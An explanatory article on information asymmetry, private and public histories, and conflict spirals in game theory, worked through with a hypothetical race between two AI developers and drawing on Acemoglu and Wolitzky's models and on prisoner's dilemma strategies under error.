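# Information asymmetry and partial private histories in simulations of AI competition

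## What does it mean for each player to have a partial, private record?

Information asymmetry means that the parties to a contest, trade or negotiation know different things. The standard way to describe it comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Information asymmetry matters in arms races, and in the race between companies and states to build powerful AI, because rivals keep much of their work secret and watch each other through leaks, satellite pictures and guesswork. Researchers study such races with equations, with computer simulations whose players follow fixed rules, and more recently with simulations in which large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) choose the moves. Whoever builds such a model or simulation has to decide what each player sees. A player that has seen only part of what happened,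 and cannot tell what its rival has seen, may respond sensibly to its own record and still help start a conflict that neither side wanted.

### Two developers and five events

Imagine two AI developers, North and South, racing each other. Five things happen over a few months. The left-hand column below gives the *history*, the full list of events and moves so far. Each developer has only its own partial record, shown in one of the other two columns.

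| What happened | North's record | South's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. North secretly trains a larger model. | We trained a larger model. | (no entry) |
| 2. A fault stops one of South's data centres. | South's online services slowed down for two days. South has probably moved its chips to a secret training run. | A fault stopped one of our data centres. |
| 3. North publishes safety tests. | We published tests of our older model, as a sign of good faith. | North published tests of its best model. |
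| 4. South copies North's model weights undetected. | (no entry) | We copied the weights of North's best model. |
| 5. North tightens security because its insurer asked for it. | We met the insurer's new conditions. | North changed its access rules a week after we copied the weights. It has found out. |

(Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, and enough computers, can run the model.)

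North's and South's columns are *private histories*. A private history is the part of the history that one player has seen, including any errors, and that the other players cannot read. South's last entry is an understandable mistake, since North changed its rules a week after South copied the weights and most people would connect the two. South cannot see the insurer's letter, and North does not know that South now expects retaliation. If South responds by rushing its next training run, North will see a hostile step with no apparent cause, and North's own mistaken entry for event 2 will make that step look like part of a pattern.

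Event 3 belongs to the *public history*, a record that every player sees and knows the others see. The two sides still form different beliefs from the published document, because each interprets it using its own private history. North knows that the tests cover its second-best model. South has no entry for event 1, so it mistakenly assumes that the tests cover North's best model and that the weights it copied are from that model too.

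*Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) defines private and public histories for repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice round after round. Under *private monitoring*, each player gets its own noisy signal of the others' moves at the end of each round and does not see the others' signals. A player's private history at the start of round t is therefore a list of its own t − 1 past moves and t − 1 past signals. Under *public monitoring*, all players see the same signal each round, and the list of those signals is the public history.

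This limits what a player can plan. A *strategy* is a complete plan that assigns a move to every record the player might have. Under private monitoring, North cannot adopt the plan "retaliate if South steals the weights", because a theft that leaves no trace never enters North's record. It can only plan to retaliate if it sees signs of a theft. In Mailath and Morris's games, a player's payoff depends only on its own move and its own signal, so the player cannot work out what the rival did from its payoff. A real North, however, might well learn of the theft from its falling sales.

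Most real contests mix public and private records. *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Kartik and Nayyar, 2019) splits what each player knows at any moment into a common part, which both players have and keep, and a private part, which only that player has. Each player has only its own observations and moves if the common part is empty, and everyone sees everything if the private parts are empty. For North and South, the published tests go into the common part and the rest of the table goes into the private parts. That includes event 5, which North records as its own move and South records as a signal of that move.

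### Hidden moves and hidden aims

South did not see one of North's moves, the secret training run. Game theorists call it *imperfect information* when a player does not see some of the moves made so far. Chess and go are games of perfect information, as Golling, Koch and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Evaluation of Military Simulations*, since both players see every move.

South also does not know what sort of rival it faces. North might be content to share the field, or it might want to win at any cost. A player's *type* is a fixed fact about it, such as its aims or capability, that only the player itself knows. Uncertainty about another player's type is called *incomplete information*. It is easy to confuse with imperfect information, but a player can have either problem without the other. A chess player, for example, sees every move but may not know whether the opponent would settle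 for a draw.

The treatment of unknown aims as types goes back to a three-part paper of 1967–68 by John Harsanyi, an economist at Berkeley. Game theorists had by then written a great deal about hidden moves but had made little progress with hidden aims. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) attributes the difficulty to an endless regress. North's best move depends on what North thinks South wants, on what North thinks South thinks North wants, and so on.

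His solution was to imagine that chance assigns each player a type before the game begins. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of each assignment. Not knowing what a rival wants then means not having seen an earlier move, the one made by chance. This turns a game of incomplete information into a game of imperfect information, which theorists already had tools to analyze.

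Harsanyi illustrated this with two firms that compete on price. Neither knows the other's costs and financial resources, or how much the other has found out about its own. He represented this uncertainty as four chance draws at the start. Two set the firms' costs and resources, and two set how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the two draws that concern itself. Harsanyi's types therefore included what a player knows as well as what it wants or can do.

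Harsanyi also dealt with uncertainty about what a rival knows, which arises in any secretive race. Suppose North does not know whether South has heard about the larger model. Harsanyi argued that this matters to North because it determines whether South can follow a plan such as "speed up if North has trained a larger model, hold steady if it has not". South cannot follow that plan if it has heard nothing. The same method can therefore handle North's doubt about South's knowledge by treating it as doubt about which strategies are open to South.

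The method assumes that everyone knows the dealer's odds. Harsanyi kept to this assumption for most of the paper and later extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit any single set of odds. The assumption is convenient for the modeller, but it is a strong one. Nobody draws AI developers from a population in which a known share are ruthless, and two real rivals could easily start from different guesses about how common ruthless developers are.

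### Knowing what the other side knows

Both North and South know that North tightened its security, but North does not know that South noticed. Philosophers call a fact *mutual knowledge* if everyone in a group knows it, and *common knowledge* if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, and each may think that she alone knows. When one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, even though nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

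Such an announcement can change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, diners at a barbecue may have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except her own. Suppose two of them are messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which everyone could already see, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody wipes at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring. She concludes that her own face is messy, so both wipe at the second ring. They can reason this way because the announcement let each of them know that the other knew someone was messy.

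If North published a notice about its new access rules, the change (event 5) would become common knowledge, and North would at least know that South was drawing conclusions from it. The reason for the change would be harder to make common knowledge, because South would have to believe what North said about its insurer.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) sort the ways poor information leads to conflict into three types, which fit the example well.

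- *Mistrust* is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, which is to say incomplete information about its type. In their models it comes down to one number, the probability p that a player gives to its rival being a type that always acts aggressively.
- *Misperception* is faulty observation of a rival's moves. It too has a number, the chance ε that a peaceful move looks like an aggressive one. (Acemoglu and Wolitzky write π for it.)
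- *Misunderstanding* is not knowing what the rival saw, or how far it now trusts you.

South doubts North's intentions, which is mistrust. South also mistakes the new access rules, a harmless move, for a response to the theft, which is misperception. North does not know that South has interpreted the rules this way, which is misunderstanding.

Mistrust needs no record, since two developers can doubt each other's aims before either has done anything. Misperception needs a record with errors in it, but that record can be public. Suppose North and South both rely on an inspection body, and the inspectors wrongly report a hostile move by North. North reads the report too, so it knows that South has been misled, and if South turns unfriendly the next week, North can attribute this to the report. Now suppose South relies on its own analysts instead, and they make the same error at the same rate.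 North no longer finds out when they make it, so it cannot tell whether South is responding to a mistake or is actually hostile. Only private signals produce this uncertainty. The comparison also assumes, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky do explicitly, that both sides start out knowing how much each mistrusts the other. Otherwise, they could misunderstand each other before the first move.

The terms "mistrust" and "misperception" are not standard. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1976 book has "misperception" in its title, wrote mostly about what they call mistrust. They use "misperception" only for signals of a rival's moves, but accept that one could reasonably extend it to noisy signals of a rival's type.

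Acemoglu and Wolitzky also give real cases, as illustrations rather than tests of the theory. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, they write, most Americans saw the visit as consistent with existing policy, while China saw a significant escalation. At the start of the First World War, allegations of German atrocities hardened the other side, for reasons the Germans did not understand well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that the real-world counterpart of ε, the rate of misperception, is poorly understood, and they only conjecture that it is higher where moves are hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations. Much of what AI developers do also seems hard to observe.

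*Limited memory*, which means that a player acts on only part of its own private history, can add to the confusion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study an extreme version, in which a player about to move knows only the last thing it saw the other side do. They suggest thinking of each "player" as a line of generations that inherits a quarrel without any reliable account of how it began. Large organisations can have the same problem within a single year. Suppose the people at South who watch North's security don't know about the copying because another department did it. When they notice event 5, they can't connect it to the theft, so they may conclude that North is preparing to hide something.

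Mailath and Morris use a related term, *bounded recall*, to describe a property of strategies. A strategy has bounded recall if the player's actions depend only on the last L signals, for some fixed number L. A player with a perfect memory can still adopt such a strategy, so that old grievances stop affecting its decisions.

### How one signal changes a belief

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes one form of the rule as useful for reasoning from effects to causes. To get the new probability of a hypothesis, one multiplies its probability before the evidence by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the total probability of seeing the evidence, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

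Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply the rule to a rival that may or may not be aggressive. An aggressive type always acts aggressively, and the other side always sees this correctly. A peaceful type that acts peacefully looks aggressive with probability ε. After one aggressive-looking signal, mistrust rises from p to

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) × ε).

Suppose South begins with p = 0.10 and ε is also 0.10. Out of a hundred possible Norths, ten are aggressive, and all ten look aggressive. The other ninety are peaceful, but nine of them look aggressive by mistake. South has seen an aggressive-looking move, so it is dealing with one of these nineteen, ten of which are aggressive. The probability it assigns to North being aggressive therefore rises from 10% to about 53% after a single signal.

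A smaller error rate makes false alarms rarer, but each one is more convincing. With ε = 0.01, the same signal takes South's confidence to about 92%, because South has less reason to suspect an observation error.

The model also assumes, unrealistically, that an aggressive type never acts peacefully or appears to, so one peaceful-looking move would reduce South's mistrust to zero. A real developer with bad intentions can publish safety tests like anyone else.

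If the signal is public, North can repeat this calculation, see that South now puts the chance of an aggressive North at 53%, and expect South to be somewhat less friendly. If the signal is private, North may assume that South's estimate is still 10%, or has fallen, and it will then read South's next unfriendly move as evidence about South rather than as a reaction to the signal.

### Equilibrium and escalation

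An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A game can have more than one. In the security dilemma, for example, each side may arm only because it fears the other will, and peace and conflict can both be equilibria for the same two players.

*Escalation* means a move to a more harmful or riskier level of competition, and every study measures it on its own scale. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, each player has two moves, one dovish and one hawkish, and conflict means that both chose the hawkish one. Escalation is a switch from the dovish move to the hawkish one and has no degrees, so copying a rival's weights and bombing its data centre would count the same.

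Simulations usually have finer scales. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, uses a ladder of 30 options, each with a score. Returning all forces to their starting positions scores 0, and proposing a ceasefire scores −15. Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" scores 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1000. Moving from that announcement to the forward deployment of tactical weapons adds 50 points, while moving from the tactical strike to a nuclear attack on a base in the enemy's homeland adds 125. The designer chose these gaps, so an average score depends on the spacing as well as on what the players did.

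The result also depends on which turns are compared. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) uses a different score and follows it over 14 turns. In a scenario with no crisis at the start, GPT-4, now long out of date, averaged 4.85 on the first turn, 10.80 on the eighth and 5.75 on the last. Comparing only the first and last turns would suggest that it hardly escalated, even though its score had more than doubled by the eighth. The even older GPT-3.5 climbed from 10.15 to 26.02 in the same scenario. These scores are in different units from the 125 for nuclear talk on the other ladder, and neither scale converts into the hawks and doves of the theory.

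## How can one misread move trap two players who both want peace?

In a *security dilemma*, each side arms only because it fears that the other will. Thucydides described something like it when he wrote that the growth of Athenian power alarmed Sparta and made war inevitable. Modern study of the problem began around 1950 with John Herz and Herbert Butterfield. In the 1970s Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of how such fears turn into a *spiral*, in which each side escalates in response to the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the run-up to the First World War as a classic example. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary at the time, later argued that the arms race sped up because each side took the other's arms purchases as hostile.

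Jervis attributed misreadings to psychology and errors of judgement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that two players who reason perfectly can also end up in a lasting conflict that neither wants. This requires some initial mistrust, one misread move, and a record in which the player who made the move cannot see that it was misread.

### One round, moving at the same time

In their model each player chooses between a peaceful move and a hostile one. A peaceful type gets these payoffs:

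| | Rival moves peacefully | Rival moves with hostility |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful move** | 1 | −l |
| **Hostile move** | g | 0 |

A player gets g by striking a rival that stays peaceful, and loses l by staying peaceful when the rival strikes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that g is less than 1 and l is greater than 0, so a peaceful type prefers peace with a peaceful rival but would rather fight back if an attack is coming. An aggressive type always makes the hostile move. For North and South, the two AI developers from earlier, the peaceful move might be to hold a model back for safety tests and the hostile move to rush it out.

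Suppose both move at the same time. North's mistrust is p, and North expects a peaceful South to move peacefully. A peaceful move then earns North 1 with probability 1 − p and costs it l with probability p. A hostile move earns g with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. The peaceful move is at least as good if (1 − p) − pl ≥ (1 − p)g, which rearranges to

p ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 1, peace is possible if neither side puts the chance that its rival is aggressive above the cutoff of about 0.33.

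Peace requires low mistrust on both sides. Suppose South is certain that North is peaceful, but North puts the chance of an aggressive South at 40%. North will attack. South knows about the 40%, so it expects the attack and attacks too. Even low mistrust on both sides doesn't guarantee peace. If each expects the other to attack, attacking is the best reply, so mutual conflict is always an equilibrium of this game.

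A larger g or a larger l lowers the cutoff. Jervis and others have written about what determines g and l under the name *offence-defence balance*. Weapons, geography and tactics can make it more tempting to strike first or more damaging to wait.

### One round, taking turns

Now suppose North moves first and South replies to what it sees, with the same misreading rate ε as before. If South answers every apparent attack with an attack, North can no longer gain g by surprise. A hostile move earns it 0. A peaceful move earns it 1 if South is peaceful and reads the move correctly, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − ε), and otherwise costs it l. North does best to move peacefully if

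p ≤ [1 − ε(1 + l)] / [(1 + l)(1 − ε)].

With l = 1 and ε = 0.05, this cutoff is about 0.47. Equivalently, when l = 1, North should open peacefully if it expects at least an even chance of a peaceful reply.

So taking turns makes peace easier here, because North can tolerate up to 47% mistrust instead of 33%. Taking turns helps in this way whenever ε is less than g/(1 + l), which is 25% with these numbers. It also removes the self-fulfilling war if North's mistrust is below its cutoff, because North can open with a peaceful move. If South sees that move correctly, it knows that North is peaceful and replies in kind.

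South has to guess what North has done, just as it would if they moved together, so its cutoff is still 33%. Suppose South's mistrust starts at 10%. By Bayes' rule, one hostile-looking move raises it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 69%, which is above the cutoff, so South strikes back. Two peaceful players therefore have a 5% chance of a needless conflict in a single round, even though both are playing as well as they can.

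A much less accurate observer would be safer. If ε were above roughly 22%, a hostile-looking move would leave South's mistrust below 33%, and South would disregard it. As ε rises from zero, the chance of a needless conflict in this example rises with it to about 22%, then drops to zero. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit the political scientist James Fearon with pointing out that moderately accurate signals can be the worst kind.

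### A misreading that both sides know about

A single round ends before anyone can respond to the damage, so Acemoglu and Wolitzky let the same two players meet repeatedly. North opens the odd rounds and South opens the even ones. Types never change, errors in different rounds are independent, and each player cares only about the current round. Both start with the same mistrust, which is below the opener's cutoff, and ε is less than g/(1 + l). The running example meets these conditions, since its mistrust of 10% is below the cutoff of 47% and its ε of 5% is below 25%.

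Suppose first that North and South both rely on the same reports from inspectors. In round 1, North makes a peaceful move, but the inspectors report it as hostile. South's mistrust rises to 69%, and South replies with a hostile move. South moves first in round 2. It sees only about a 29% chance of a peaceful reply, so it attacks.

North has read the mistaken report, so it expected this attack from a peaceful South as much as from an aggressive one. Its mistrust therefore stays at 10%, and it opens round 3 peacefully again. The inspectors have a 95% chance of reporting correctly, and if they do, South's mistrust falls to zero and it replies peacefully. South then opens round 4 peacefully, and if the inspectors report correctly again, North learns that South is peaceful too. If the inspectors make a second mistake in round 3, South's mistrust rises to 98%, but North's is still 10%, and North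 tries again in round 5.

How many bad reports it takes to start the trouble depends on the initial mistrust. After n hostile reports about moves that a peaceful rival would have made peacefully, and no peaceful reports, mistrust is

p / (p + (1 − p)εⁿ).

If South had started at 1% instead of 10%, one mistaken report would have raised that only to 17%, and South would have let the matter pass. Two in a row would have raised it to 80%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that under the conditions above, two peaceful players with a public record eventually reach peace with probability 1, however unlucky their start.

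### A misreading that only one side knows about

Now suppose each developer relies on its own analysts. In round 1, North moves peacefully and South's analysts misread the move. South's mistrust goes to 69%, as before, and South opens round 2 with an attack.

North has no report to explain the hostile move it has just seen. South may be aggressive, South may have misread round 1, or South may have moved peacefully in round 2 and North's own analysts misread the move. If South is peaceful, the chance of at least one misreading in the two rounds is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. North's mistrust therefore rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0975), or about 53%. This is above 47%, so North attacks in round 3, and both sides attack in every round from then on.

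| Round | Opener | Public record: mistrust afterwards | Private records: mistrust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North, peaceful but misread | South 69%, North 10% | South 69%, North 10% |
| 2 | South, hostile | South 69%, North 10% | South 69%, North 53% |
| 3 | North | Peaceful move. South 0%, North 10% | Hostile move. South 69%, North 53% |
| 4 | South | Peaceful move. South 0%, North 0% | Hostile move. South 69%, North 53% |

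(The public column assumes that the inspectors make no further mistakes.)

The numbers in the last column stop changing after round 2 because hostile moves no longer carry any information. A move is evidence about a player's type only if the two types would have moved differently. By round 3, South knows that either type of North would attack after what it saw in round 2, so the attack doesn't change South's mistrust. North reasons the same way about round 4. A peaceful move would immediately reveal the player's type, but neither player makes one. At 53% mistrust, North thinks a peaceful move has only a 44% chance of a peaceful reply, when the true chance is 95% because South is peaceful.

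Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with the "war trap" in a 2013 model by the economists Dominic Rohner, Mathias Thoenig and Fabrizio Zilibotti. In that model, only one side is unsure of the other's type, and it can never become certain that its rival is bad. Its beliefs must eventually settle, possibly at a point where both types of rival would start a war, so it learns nothing from the fighting.

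In the model, North does not see South's hostile reply in round 1, which may seem unrealistic. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that this assumption makes no difference to their results. If North did see the reply, its mistrust would rise immediately to 69%, and it would be even more ready to attack in round 3.

The trap only occurs if errors are fairly rare, because North's mistrust must be above its cutoff even after two chances for error. With initial mistrust at 10%, this holds for ε up to about 6.6%. At 7%, North's mistrust after round 2 would be 45%, just under its cutoff of 46%, and it would give South another chance. Initial mistrust must also be high enough for South to react to the first misreading. At 1%, as with the public record, South would ignore it and no trouble would start.

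The misreading also has to come in round 1. If South reads North's first move correctly, it knows from then on that North is peaceful. North may later misread South and turn hostile for a while, but South will keep opening peacefully until North sees one of these moves. So two peaceful players in this example have a 5% chance of entering a conflict that never ends in the model.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think private misreadings are usually the realistic case. A country can rarely tell whether its rival sees its military spending as normal or provocative, or whether the rival blames a border skirmish on a hot-headed lieutenant or on a change of strategy. They also cite a study by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues of Croatian villages, some of which could pick up nationalist programmes that Serbian radio stations made for Serbs. The villages with reception voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist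 parties and had more anti-Serb graffiti. In an experiment by the same researchers, hearing the stations increased anti-Serb feeling among Croatian students. This is good evidence that one side's words can make people on the other side more hostile, even when the words weren't meant for them. But it covers only one step of a spiral, and doesn't show Serbs misunderstanding the Croatian response and becoming more hostile in turn.

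### Players who forget how it began

Most real conflicts end, which a model of permanent traps can't explain. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) gives the players the limited memory described earlier, which makes conflicts start and stop. It is as if North and South each kept changing leaders. Each new leader sees one move by the rival, replies to it, opens the next round and then leaves. The leaders know which round it is and how earlier leaders would have behaved.

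In round 1, North opens peacefully, but South's leader misreads the move. Her mistrust is 69%, so she replies with hostility and opens round 2 with an attack. The North leader who sees this attack can't tell whether the trouble began with an error in round 1 or in round 2. His mistrust is 53%, as it was in the trap, and he opens round 3 with an attack.

South's next leader sees that attack and counts three chances for an error. If North is peaceful, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, which leaves her mistrust at 44%. This is below 47%, so she opens round 4 peacefully, although she has only ever seen North attack. If North is peaceful too and reads her move correctly, the conflict ends.

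In general, a leader who sees hostility after n chances for error has mistrust of

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)).

As n grows, it becomes almost certain that even two peaceful sides would have entered a conflict by accident by now. Being in conflict is then weak evidence about the rival, and mistrust falls back towards p. Once it drops below the cutoff, whoever opens the next round tries peace, and the count restarts. Anyone who sees hostility in round 4 knows that it can't be left over from an earlier conflict, so mistrust jumps back to 69%, and a new conflict lasts until the next restart in round 7.

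Players with full memories never reach this point. In round 100 of the trap, North still remembers that South was already hostile in round 2, when there had been only two chances for a mistake. A forgetful North knows only that there is a conflict now, and can attribute it to accidents that may have happened over the many earlier rounds.

In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky say a spiral requires some limit on memory or on information about past signals. Their later work on traps clarifies that private signals are enough to start a conflict and keep it going, even among players who remember everything they saw, and that forgetting is what allows it to end.

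Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main historical example is Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902. Four quieter decades followed. Conflict resumed in the 1940s, partly because the Conservatives feared permanent exclusion from power. In 1948 the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán set off riots in Bogotá, which the Conservatives took as a Liberal move against them, and a long civil war followed. The parties agreed to share power in 1957. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez arranged the agreement. They take this as a sign that the two sides had not softened, which fits a model in which beliefs change but preferences don't.

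Colombia does look like a series of cycles, but many other theories would predict cycles too, including ones in which the parties wear each other out. Support for this particular theory would require evidence that the people who made peace had come to see the hostility as an accident that revealed little about the other side. In *Cycles of Distrust*, the working paper behind the 2014 article, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2012) acknowledge that empirical work would be needed to find out whether this reasoning ends real conflicts.

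Acemoglu and Wolitzky also check whether the cycles depend on such an artificial kind of memory. In their main example, ε is 4%, initial mistrust is 10% and the cutoff is 25%, which gives a fresh start every ten rounds. Real leaders seem unlikely to all make peace on schedule, so the working paper also considers leaders who don't know what round it is. These leaders can't count the chances for error, and in equilibrium they randomize. With the same numbers, a leader who sees hostility tries peace about 8% of the time, so conflicts end at irregular intervals. If leaders know the date and remember any fixed number of the most recent signals, there are still infinitely many rounds in which a leader who has seen only hostility tries peace with some probability. The timing is no longer regular, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky could not fully work out the equilibrium.

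### Are needless conflicts rare?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned the spiral model into a formal game in work from 1997 and 2005. In one of his models, each side gets a noisy signal of the other's type before they play a single round. Sometimes a signal is wrong and two peaceful states fight, which Kydd called a tragic spiral. He argued that tragic spirals are probably a small proportion of the conflicts we observe, and that the proportion should shrink as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree that this is true of a single round, but disagree about what happens over many rounds when players have short memories.

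For the running example, the table below gives the share of rounds in which two peaceful players are in conflict, meaning that at least one of them makes a hostile move.

| Chance of misreading (ε) | Conflict in a single round | Rounds between fresh starts, short memory | Conflict in the long run, short memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 12 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 118 | 5.7% |

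Cutting the error rate by a factor of fifty cuts conflict in a single round by the same factor, but when players have short memories, it cuts long-run conflict by less than half. Accidents become much rarer, but each one looks much more deliberate, so players take far longer to believe that the conflict was an accident. As the error rate ε goes to zero, the long-run conflict rate levels off just below 5.7%.

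Kydd's claim was about the share of all conflicts that are between two peaceful players. If one player in ten is aggressive, 19% of randomly matched pairs contain at least one aggressive player, and these pairs are always in conflict. In a single round with ε at 5%, the share of conflicts between peaceful players is about 18%. With ε at 0.1%, it is 0.4%, much as Kydd expected. With short memories, the same reduction in ε only lowers the share from 29% to 20%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that this is closer to the older view of Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, two theorists of international politics who thought states often end up fighting without wanting to.

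Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that needless conflict survives very small error rates only in the short-memory model. With full memories and private records, the chance of falling into the permanent trap equals ε, so it goes to zero as errors disappear. Which result is more relevant to a real rivalry depends on how much its leaders know about how the quarrel began. The players in the table must also know the error rate and count correctly over as many as 118 rounds, which is a demanding assumption.

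The initial mistrust matters too. If it falls to 1% while ε is 0.1%, long-run conflict in the example drops from 5.7% to about 0.6%. In *Cycles of Distrust*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the losses from conflict disappear if mistrust and the error rate both go to zero, but not if the error rate goes to zero alone. A mediator, such as the United Nations, that only helps each side watch the other more accurately will therefore prevent some conflicts and prolong the rest. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that it could do more good by also reducing mistrust, or by helping each side recognize when the other has misread its actions. Helping them recognize misreadings would move the players from private records towards public ones, though Acemoglu and Wolitzky concede that removing all misunderstanding may be very difficult.

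### How much depends on the assumptions?

Because the players are assumed to care only about the current round, they never make a peaceful move just to find out how the rival will respond. In round 3 of the trap, a peaceful opening gives North a 44% chance of gaining 1 and a 56% chance of losing 1, so on average North does about 0.11 worse than by attacking. But if the peaceful opening works, South will open the next round peacefully. If North alone gave the next round even a third of the weight of the current one, the peaceful opening would be worth trying.

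Kydd found something similar in a two-round game, where peaceful players may open peacefully even though their mistrust is too high for peace in a single round. With g = 0.5, l = 1, no misreadings and equal weight on both rounds, the cutoff for simultaneous moves rises from 33% to 60%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that a forward-looking leader might break a trap, and give Nelson Mandela as an example of such leadership. At the 1995 Rugby World Cup he wore the jersey of the South African team, which people had until then associated with apartheid. They leave adding such leaders to the model for future work.

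Private records can do harm even when players are patient. Wolitzky has studied a different game, in which one side is tempted to take advantage of the other. That side repeatedly claims a share of some resource, and the other sees a noisy signal of the claim before deciding whether to resist. If both sides see the signal and are patient enough, they can sustain almost any division with little risk of conflict. If only the responder sees it, then even among patient players, no equilibrium within a large class of strategies leaves the responder with anything.

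The trap is permanent only if types are fixed, which is another strong assumption, since governments and chief executives change. Suppose that South has a 10% chance of getting new leaders in every round, and that new leaders have a 10% chance of being aggressive. If nothing else in the model changed, North's mistrust would fall from 53% to about 49% after one round and 45% after two, and North would then try peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that changing types would be a second cause of cycles in their short-memory model.

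Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti found that exposure to ethnic conflict in Uganda in the early 2000s lowered people's general trust and strengthened their ethnic identity. If fighting can change what people want as well as what they believe, a conflict that began by mistake may turn peaceful players into aggressive ones. The rival's mistrust would then become accurate, and correcting the original misreading would no longer be enough to end the conflict.

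The last assumption is that errors go in only one direction, so a single peaceful-looking move is enough to identify the rival's type. The proof that public records lead to peace relies on this assumption. If errors went in both directions, a single peaceful-looking move would reduce South's mistrust but not remove it.

In *Cycles of Distrust*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyze how errors in both directions affect the cycles. If hostile moves look peaceful 4% of the time in the ten-round example, a leader who sees hostility very late in a cycle has mistrust of about 18%. This is below the 25% cutoff, so the regular fresh starts continue. If hostile moves look peaceful 20% of the time, mistrust is 35% and the regular fresh starts disappear. These errors now end many conflicts early, so two peaceful sides spend less time fighting, and a leader who sees hostility has better reason to blame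 the rival. A conflict then lasts until the next hostile move that looks peaceful, which takes five rounds on average.

Conflict can become permanent even when errors run both ways, so that peaceful moves sometimes look hostile and hostile moves sometimes look peaceful. Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti find war traps in a model that allows both kinds of error, though only one of its two sides is uncertain about the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that a trap can arise when both sides are uncertain, but their proof covers only errors that make a peaceful move look hostile.

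## Which strategies keep cooperation going when records contain errors?

The peaceful players in the last section had no wish to attack a rival they trusted. Real competitors may be tempted even then. If South holds its model back for safety tests, North can win customers by rushing its own model out, however friendly South is. The standard model of this problem is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player either *cooperates* (here, holds back) or *defects* (rushes). A common choice of payoffs is:

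| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the rival does, so both players defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. If the game repeats, each player can respond to the rival's earlier moves, so a defector may lose more in later rounds than it gains in the current one. Cooperation then depends on the threat of retaliation, so errors in the players' records can do it a lot of damage.

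An *execution error* occurs when a player makes a move it did not intend, for example if a team at South releases a model without permission. A *perception error* occurs when the rival misreads a move. A player usually knows about its own execution errors, but it may never learn that a rival has misread it. In most of the work below, each side knows the other's payoffs, so any breakdown in cooperation comes from errors rather than mistrust.

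### Why strict retaliation breaks down

*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. It won the first of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the 1980s, against 13 other entries. Suppose North and South both play it, and each move has a 1% chance of coming out wrong. The table gives the chance of each result in the next round.

| Last round | Next: both cooperate | Next: only North defects | Next: only South defects | Next: both defect |
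|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Only North defected | 0.99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 0.99% |
| Only South defected | 0.99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| Both defected | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 98.01% |

After one mistaken defection, the two sides take turns retaliating. Only another error can end this, and that error is as likely to lead to constant mutual defection as to mutual cooperation.

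Each column of the table adds up to 100%, so if the pair spent a quarter of its time in each of the four situations, it would enter each one as often as it left. Any situation can lead to any other, so the pair drifts towards this even split wherever it starts. The average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) calculate the same value in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*.

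The same is true for any error rate above zero and below 100%. A lower rate only delays the damage. The first error comes after about 50 rounds on average if the rate is 1%, and after about 500 if it is 0.1%. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even when errors are arbitrarily rare. This applies to the long run, though. Two players who meet only 20 times, with a 1% error rate, have a 67% chance of making no errors.

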